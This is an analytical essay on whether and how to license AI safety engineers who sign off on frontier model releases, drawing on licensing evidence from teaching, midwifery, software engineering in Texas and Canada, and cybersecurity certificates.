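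Texas had earlier made it easier to become a teacher. From 1999 it let new kinds of organizations train teachers, and in 2001 it dropped the requirement that trainees practice in a classroom. For-profit training companies soon entered the market. Deneault and Riehl estimate that the changes increased the number of certified teachers per person by about 40 percent relative to other states.

Teachers from the for-profit programs were 10 percentage points more likely to quit within five years than those with standard training, and their students learned slightly less. But they often replaced teachers with no certificate, who did worse still. The two effects canceled out, and the economists found no net change in students' achievement, although they could not rule out a moderate decline.

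*Teacher Shortages* (Law and Marks, 2026), a brief for the free-market Archbridge Institute, reports that states with larger increases in testing standards issued fewer new licenses and later reported teacher shortages in more subjects. It recommends that states let candidates prove their academic ability in other ways, such as through grades, or offset a weak result on one part of a test with a strong result on another. Allowing such offsets would be risky when licensing AI safety engineers, because an excellent score on law doesn't make up for being unable to test a model.

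Customers of home improvement services seem to care little about licenses. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) used transaction records from a large online platform and found that customers' choices depended more on a professional's reviews than on whether the platform had verified a license. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers.

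### Why the results differ

The studies examine different kinds of change. Midwives went from having no rules to having some, and their training often covered cleanliness, which could prevent infections that were killing many mothers. Texas made an existing exam harder. Anderson and colleagues note that earlier research on small changes to existing licensing rules found little effect on patients' health. A license for AI safety engineers would be the first in its field, as the midwives' was, and would be most likely to help if it enforced an equally basic practice, such as testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

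The effect of a shortage also depends on what employers do when they can't find a license holder. Texas schools had to staff every class, so a shortage of certified teachers meant more uncertified ones. A developer that couldn't find a licensed signer could wait, which would be inconvenient but safe. It could also give the job to an overworked signer, or keep using the model internally if the law allowed it.

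The economists also measured quality in different ways. Customer reviews are a poor measure of fire risk, because a homeowner can tell whether an electrician was punctual and polite but may never learn about a loose wire behind the wall. College admission scores are an even less direct measure of the result that matters. Maternal deaths are a direct measure, because the midwifery laws were meant to prevent them.

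### Average quality and rare disasters

In the midwives' era, about one birth in 150 killed the mother, so deaths were common enough for economists to detect an improvement. AI disasters should be far rarer, and a license could prevent many of them while barely changing the average quality of engineers' work.

Suppose there are 100 licensed signers. When a model has a dangerous ability, 95 of them miss it once in 1,000 times and five careless ones miss it once in 20. If a better exam removed the five careless signers, the average detection rate would rise from 99.66 to 99.9 percent. Missed dangers would fall by 71 percent, but a study could easily fail to detect the gain of about a quarter of a percentage point in the average.

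Confirming the improvement by counting disasters would also take far too long. If 20 dangerous models a year went to randomly chosen signers, the exam would reduce misses from one every 14 or 15 years to one every 50 years.

This makes the study of teachers more encouraging than it first seems, because stricter rules improved the bottom of the quality range and left the average roughly unchanged. But licensing could also make disasters more likely. If every engineer learned the same way to test a model for the exam, they might all miss the same new danger, even if each did excellent work on familiar ones.

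NSPE makes a similar case for engineering licenses in its response to an Archbridge index of state licensing burdens, which includes the PE license in 48 states. It argues that market forces can't replace engineers' standards of competence and accountability when public safety is at stake. This is plausible for rare disasters, but the response contains no accident figures. With so little data on engineering safety, a legislature would have to rely mostly on accident investigations and its own judgment.

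### An illustration: how many engineers could sign?

The figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose frontier developers employ 1,000 safety engineers, most of them recent hires because the field has grown quickly:

- 350 have less than one year of experience
- 250 have one to two years
- 160 have two to three years
- 100 have three to four years
- 140 have four years or more

In the table's scenarios, the licensing board holds one exam a year, everyone takes it as soon as they are eligible, those who fail try again the next year, and nobody joins or leaves. The table shows three possible pass rates because rates on engineering exams vary from about 40 percent in California to more than 80 percent in Idaho, according to Hur and colleagues.

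| Experience required | Pass rate | Licensed after first exam | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 40% | 56 | 130 | 238 |
| Four years | 60% | 84 | 178 | 311 |
| Four years | 80% | 112 | 214 | 363 |
| Two years | 40% | 160 | 356 | 614 |
| Two years | 60% | 240 | 486 | 794 |
| Two years | 80% | 320 | 584 | 917 |

In the second row, for example, 140 people take the first exam and 84 pass. The next year, the 56 who failed join 100 newly eligible engineers, and 94 of those 156 pass, bringing the two-year total to 178 passes.

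The experience rule initially affects the number of license holders more than the pass rate does. A two-year rule with a 40 percent pass rate produces more license holders after the first exam than a four-year rule with an 80 percent pass rate.

If five developers each have 12 major releases or updates a year, and each release needs five signatures (four from specialists and one for the whole safety case), the 84 license holders would provide 300 signatures a year, or about 3.6 each. If each signature takes six weeks of work, the average signer would spend about 21 weeks a year on them, which is manageable.

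The signers would not be spread evenly. An average developer would have about 17, or only about four in each of the four specialties, and a small developer might have no licensed expert in biological weapons. With so few signers, one resignation could stop a release.

The shortage would give each signer's refusal more weight. It would also give developers a good argument for lowering the pass mark or delaying the law, and it might tempt an overworked signer to skim the evidence.

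Higher pay would be a minor problem by comparison. If signers earned $400,000 a year, a premium of 11 to 18 percent would add $44,000 to $72,000 to each salary. For all 84 signers, that would cost at most about $6 million a year, or $1.2 million per developer. This is less than a quarter of a percent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold.

Licensing everyone already in the field without an exam would avoid the early shortage, but it would also license the weakest engineers, and evidence from teaching suggests that licensing is best at screening out weak candidates. A temporary license would be safer. One route in Texas lets new teachers who have passed an exam in their subject teach for a year on a probationary license while they finish their training and take a second exam. Similarly, a safety engineer with two years of experience could pass the practical exam and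 then sign alongside an experienced colleague, but could not yet approve a release alone.

### Foreign researchers and rival jurisdictions

Many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and getting a license tends to be harder for newcomers. *Occupational Licensing and Immigrants* (2020) reports that immigrants are more likely to have a license the longer they have lived in the country, and less likely if their English is poor. Immigrants who get a license seem to gain about as much in pay as US-born workers do, after adjusting for English ability.

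A broad licensing requirement could keep foreign researchers out of the US. When a job requires a license, an applicant for an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally must have the license before the government approves the petition. If the board accepted only American experience, a researcher from London or Toronto could be unable to get the job without a license that itself required working in the US. Requiring a license only for the final signature would mostly solve this, because the researcher could join the team unlicensed and qualify later. The board should also count work at developers and public bodies abroad.

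A license would do less to make a researcher on an H-1B visa independent. If they lose their job, they usually have at most 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them, change their immigration status or leave the country, even if they keep the license. Congress could give licensed safety engineers more time, perhaps a year, especially if they were dismissed after refusing to sign.

Developers might also try to avoid a strict state's rules by moving the work. If Illinois required a license only for engineers who work in Illinois, a company could have its safety case signed in Texas. Illinois could prevent this by applying the rule to any frontier model offered to people in the state, wherever the engineers work. The company would then have to find a licensed signer or stop serving customers there. The European Union similarly requires a Qualified Person to certify imported batches of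 medicine as well as those made in the EU.

If several states passed such laws, they would need to recognize one another's licenses, or a single release might require signatures from three boards. A national exam would make mutual recognition much easier.

Licensing American engineers would not stop a foreign developer from posting a model's weights online for anyone to download, without a licensed engineer's approval. How much that weakens the case for licensing depends on how capable the foreign model is. If it is as dangerous as the American models, requiring an engineer's approval protects the public from only some of the danger. If it is well behind, delaying an American model by a few weeks would do little harm and could still prevent a disaster that the foreign model could not yet cause.

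## How computing professionals and their employers have responded

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013. Few people applied, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computer scientists, opposed the license. In Canada, where the law generally reserves the title "engineer" for license holders, technology companies have fought regulators over the title in court and lobbied to change the law.

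### Texas and the ACM

Texas has restricted the title "engineer" since 1937. In June 1998 its engineering board added software engineering to the fields it licenses. The board expected licensing to improve programmers' education and the way companies develop software, according to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002), an article by two professors who were skeptical from the start.

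Opponents reacted quickly with a bill in the 1999 legislative session that would have halted the new licenses, at least for a while, and let people use company certificates with "engineer" in the name, such as Microsoft's. The bill died in committee. Some opponents warned that technology companies would leave the state, but by 2002 there was no clear sign that any had.

The Texas board had asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define what a software exam should measure. The two societies had worked together since 1993 on projects such as a code of ethics and a summary of what software engineers should know. In May 1999 ACM's council opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In June 2000 ACM withdrew from the joint committee, which it thought had become too closely tied to the license.

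ACM objected partly because a software engineer could get a license only by becoming a professional engineer (PE), and the PE exams covered subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. ACM also worried that the public would take a license as an assurance that its holder could build dependable software, when nobody knew enough to give that assurance. Some members of an ACM panel hoped that licensing would help the field mature, and Sharma makes the same argument for licensing AI engineers.

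A separate ACM task force studied software that lives depend on, such as the code in aircraft and medical implants. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), its chairs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, explained its unanimous conclusion that a PE license would be neither practical nor effective, and might do harm.

Many of their objections concerned the PE system itself. Nearly everyone who wrote such software worked for a company or the government and would be exempt. Most states' licenses didn't name a specialty, so a bridge designer could decide for herself whether she was competent to approve the software in a medical device. A new license for AI safety engineers could avoid both problems by covering developers' employees and naming specialties.

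The task force also couldn't see where licensing should stop, since a single system might involve designers, programmers, testers and managers. Requiring a license only for the final approval would largely solve this. As Knight and Leveson pointed out, in construction only the person who authorizes a design for submission to the state needs a license, however many others worked on it.

Their warning about lawsuits is harder to answer. American courts had rejected malpractice claims against programmers because programming was not a licensed profession. If it became one, juries would decide which practices were negligent, and insurers would probably charge engineers less for avoiding them. Courts and insurers could gradually come to define good engineering. An AI safety engineer's insurer might prefer a well-documented standard test to a week of improvised attacks, even if the attacks were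 more likely to find a new danger.

By May 2002, Texas had 44 licensed software engineers. No software exam existed yet, but people with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, could get a license without taking exams if they accepted closer scrutiny and provided more references. The Rice professors wrote that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it in four years, and graduates working at Texas software companies told them it was basically invisible there. This is one university's experience, but the small number of licenses supports it, since Texas had many thousands of programmers.

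### A national exam with few takers

NSPE, the IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA (the American arm of the electrical engineers' society) and the Texas board developed the national exam, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). In early 2018 NCEES announced that it would drop the exam after April 2019. It had given the exam five times since 2013, to 81 candidates in total.

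The exam took place once a year, so the 81 candidates took it in the five sittings from 2013 to 2017. NCEES had scheduled two more sittings, and 19 people had registered for the first, in April 2018. If all of them showed up, the total would have reached 100 before the last sitting. The number of different people may be lower, because candidates who fail can try again.

NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. The software exam averaged about 32 candidates over two sittings, including any repeat takers.

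IEEE-USA partly blamed the general exam in engineering fundamentals, which candidates had to pass first. Many competent software engineers had not studied the material. IEEE-USA recommended that engineers who had studied it take the PE exam in computer engineering, because that exam includes the design and quality assurance of software built into devices.

### Why so few applied

In 2001, about 40 percent of American civil engineers had a PE license, compared with 10 percent of electrical engineers, according to Knight and Leveson. The main reason is probably that civil engineers' work more often needs a seal. The fundamentals exam was an obstacle for programmers, but it doesn't explain this gap, since electrical engineering students are much better prepared for it than most programmers are.

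David Parnas, a computer scientist who supports licensing, says that what is missing is "demand-side legislation", his term for laws that create reserved acts (work that only licensed people may do). In *Software Engineering*, Parnas (2021) considers any progress on licensing software developers "almost inconsequential" without such laws.

If a programmer earns $60 an hour and needs 300 hours to prepare for both exams, preparing takes $18,000 worth of her time, before fees. If her employer can lawfully give the same work to someone without a license, it has little reason to pay her more when she passes. But if the law required a license holder to approve a product that earns $50 million a year, the company would readily cover the $18,000.

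Low demand for a credential can also sustain itself. Britain had offered chartered status to software engineers for about a decade by the time of the American debate, and most developers still didn't consider it important. Employers seem to have assumed that few applicants had it, so they left it out of job advertisements. Applicants then saw no benefit in getting it.

*Should Engineers Be Licensed?* (Design World, 2013) describes how a columnist got a professional engineer (PE) license in Massachusetts because he thought it would help him find a teaching job in Texas. He had enough experience to skip the exam. A board member asked whether he planned to practice engineering or only teach it, and approved him when he explained. The university that hired him did not care about the license. He still advises young engineers to consider getting one, since it can't hurt.

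Licensed safety engineers, who work in an older field that deals with physical hazards, not AI, are also becoming rarer in Massachusetts. *Total Licensed MA Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors as of date given*, which a Boston engineering trust compiled from the licensing board's data, counts professional engineers by specialty from 2003 to 2024. It has no category for software engineers.

| Specialty | January 2003 | November 2019 | October 2024 | Change, 2003 to 2024 |
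|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 194 | 104 | 58 | −70% |
| Industrial | 166 | 32 | 17 | −90% |
| Electrical | 2,231 | 2,079 | 2,074 | −7% |
| Civil | 5,497 | 7,270 | 7,836 | +43% |
| Fire protection | 204 | 354 | 396 | +94% |
| All PEs | 15,430 | 16,357 | 16,253 | +5% |

Fire protection and safety engineering had about the same number of license holders in 2003, but fire protection now has almost seven times as many. Fire protection engineers design systems for buildings, where the law often requires a seal, while many safety engineers work for a manufacturer and probably don't need a license. The figures fit Parnas's explanation, but they don't prove that the need for a license caused the difference, because retirements in a field that few young engineers enter would also reduce the number of safety engineering licenses. They do show that offering a license for safety engineers doesn't guarantee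 that engineers will want it.

Parnas also expects resistance if lawmakers create the demand. He writes that many developers are doing well and will resent having to retrain, and that some employers will dislike having engineers who must put public safety before profit. He would define the profession by what people can do, because lists of what they should know go out of date within a few years. His reasoning strengthens the case for a practical exam in AI safety.

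### Canada's fight over a title

Canada's dispute over software engineering began when the computer science department at a university in Newfoundland started a program with that name. The engineering faculty complained to the regulators, who asked the university to rename the program because its graduates would not qualify for an engineering license. By about 2002, Ontario had licensed some 300 software specialists, far more than Texas. Most had trained in related fields such as electrical engineering, and few had studied computer science. It was still unclear which software projects, if any, needed a license holder in charge.

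In July 2022, every provincial and territorial engineering regulator in Canada signed a letter stating that people without an engineering license may not use "software engineer" or similar titles, according to their national association, Engineers Canada. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, had already sued Jobber, an Edmonton software company, in December 2021, The Logic reported. It also sought an injunction against the stock photo company iStock. Only three of the two companies' many "software engineers" had APEGA permits, according to Mondaq.

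Jobber's chief executive, Sam Pillar, threatened to move the company's headquarters out of Alberta. A technology lobby group and 30 executives wrote to the province's premier that the dispute over the title "software engineer" made it harder to hire talented people. *Engineering regulators stand firm* (Snyder, 2024) describes the industry's main argument, that the title is ordinary everywhere else and doesn't require an engineering permit.

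On November 6, 2023, the Alberta government announced that it would exempt the title. APEGA's *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act* (2023) told the regulator's members that the minister would also be able to exempt related titles. Three days after the announcement, a judge refused APEGA's request for an injunction, finding that the companies' software engineers were not practicing engineering. The exemption took effect in December, according to Mondaq.

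APEGA appealed because it feared the ruling could weaken its control over other engineering titles. In 2024 the appeal court dismissed the case as moot, but also held that some of the judge's broader comments had not set a precedent. APEGA (2024) concluded that only "software engineer" is exempt. If that is right, an unlicensed person who works in Alberta as an "AI safety engineer" could still be breaking the law, unless the minister exempts that title too.

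Regulators elsewhere in Canada have continued to enforce the rule. In April 2024 the co-founder of Secoda, a Toronto data company, reported that Ontario's regulator, PEO, had given it 15 days to remove the title from its website. PEO told Snyder that such titles mislead the public into thinking the person is licensed and accountable to the regulator. According to PEO's *File a Report*, it has also persuaded a software company to change "Certified Banyan Engineer" to "CBE" in its training materials. As of May 2024, Ontario's attorney general was not planning to change the law. British Columbia has gone further and, since January 2026, has held firms registered with its regulator responsible for their employees' titles (Engineers and Geoscientists BC, *Enforcement of Title for Firms Starts January 1*, 2025).

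PEO's argument is reasonable, since the public can't easily tell which engineers answer to a regulator. The head of Engineers Canada called the complaint about hiring "a bit specious". But even if APEGA had won, Jobber's staff could have written the same code under the title "software developer". Companies had a reason to fight the rule, but it gave no one the power to stop a dangerous product. A licensing board for AI safety engineers would do better to focus on who may approve a release.

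### Voluntary certificates in cybersecurity

Certificates have been much more successful in cybersecurity, where most jobs require no license. American employers commonly ask for the CISSP or CompTIA's entry-level Security+ in job advertisements.

Some of this demand comes from the US Department of Defense. In the mid-2000s it began requiring people in many of its security jobs, including contractors, to have a certificate from an approved list. Contractors that wanted this work therefore needed certified staff, though other companies could still hire people without certificates. Since 2023 the department has also accepted certain degrees and training courses.

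Knight and Leveson argued that voluntary certification works only if most practitioners and employers support it, and that employers had largely ignored earlier software certificates. The Defense Department's example shows that a large enough buyer can create some of that support. A government that buys frontier AI models could likewise require a certified engineer to sign the safety case. It wouldn't need a licensing law to do this. However, a developer could turn down the contract and sell the same model to other customers.

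Employers' demand for a certificate is weak evidence that holders do better work. A hiring manager with 300 applications may require the CISSP, a security certification, just to reduce the number to review. Pay comparisons can also mislead, because the CISSP normally requires five years of experience. If certified staff earned $150,000 on average and uncertified staff $120,000, much of the $30,000 difference could reflect experience.

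To test whether certified security staff perform better, a study could give people with similar experience the same simulated network and compare how many planted intrusions those with and without certificates found. This would be fairer than counting security breaches, because banks hire many certified people and also attract many attackers, which could make certified staff appear to do worse. The same method could test a certificate in AI safety, using hidden abilities in a model instead of intrusions.

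Certificates also compete with other ways to fill skills gaps. In a 2025 BCS survey of technology priorities, 31 percent of respondents chose professional certifications as a solution, the same share as chose outsourcing, while 29 percent chose AI or automation.

ISACA offers certificates in AI audit and security management as well as its exam on AI risk. It plans to add a certificate in AI governance in early 2027, around the time ISC2 hopes to launch its own AI certificate. In October, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, Chris Dimitriadis, said demand for its AI training had been good, particularly in Europe, the United States and Asia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*. In a 2025 ISACA poll of more than 3,000 professionals, 32 percent said their organization gave no AI training to any employees. This suggests a need for more training,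 though ISACA makes money from providing it.

### What AI developers look for

A frontier AI developer needs certificates less than a hospital hiring its first AI security specialist does, because the developer's own researchers can read a candidate's code and papers or set a practical test. In 2025 Anthropic told applicants for jobs in alignment research, the study of how to make models behave as intended, that they did not need formal certifications or educational credentials. It looked for engineering experience and some background in AI research.

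One company's criteria for one kind of job don't show how the whole industry hires. But if other developers use similar criteria, a voluntary safety certificate will do little for an engineer's career, and the strongest candidates will have the least reason to get one. Developers would have to care about the credential only if a law, a major customer or an insurer required it.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the development of the most capable AI. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Both times he was discussing licensing for companies and models, not for individual engineers. A licensed employee might approve a release more quickly than an agency would, but a developer that objected to waiting for an agency would probably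 also object to waiting for an employee.

### What practitioners think

Many computing professionals say they want some kind of credential. In a survey that BCS presented in September 2026, four in five members wanted recognized training or certification in AI ethics. O'Sullivan reported that 35 percent of respondents to the same survey named AI as the biggest skills gap and seven in ten put it among the top three. In a separate YouGov survey for BCS, the British public also favored professional registration.

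The members' answers don't show how many would accept a license, because "training or certification" could mean an afternoon course or an exam that a third of candidates fail. People who join a professional body probably value credentials more than other programmers do, and BCS itself offers courses and professional registration. Several professional bodies also supported the software PE exam, but it attracted about 16 candidates a year.

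The replies to Schneier's 2024 blog post on Sharma's proposal were more skeptical. They came from a few self-selected readers, many of them anonymous, but some raised problems that surveys miss. One reader thought licensing works only in slow-moving fields that agree on best practice. Another pointed out that doctors and lawyers are spread across the country and well known in their communities, while AI designers work in a few places and rarely meet the public. Bad work therefore does less damage to a designer's reputation. This gives a board another reason to publish its disciplinary decisions.

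Another reader predicted a closed shop like accountancy, where in his view junior staff do most of the work and the partners who sign take most of the fees. An AI developer could end up with a similar divide between a few well-paid signers and the evaluators who run the tests. A rule on responsible charge and a way for evaluators to send objections straight to the board would both help.

A few readers defended licensing. One thought regulatory supervision worked well for medicines and medical devices, and another compared a license to a driving test, which anyone competent can pass. A third reader liked Sharma's paper but thought the Hippocratic oath was never meant for corporate employees. He suggested a professional duty for people who use AI on behalf of individual clients, much as physicians prescribe drugs that companies make. Such a duty could protect a patient or a legal client, but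 it would do nothing about a model that was too dangerous to release.

The most serious objection came from a reader who feared that licensing would make AI systems seem legitimate while people avoided harder decisions about whether to build them. ACM had a similar fear about software in 1999. A licensed engineer's signature could easily reassure the public more than the evidence justifies, especially if a developer used it in advertising. The law could require any public mention of the signature to link to the engineer's list of what the tests did not cover.
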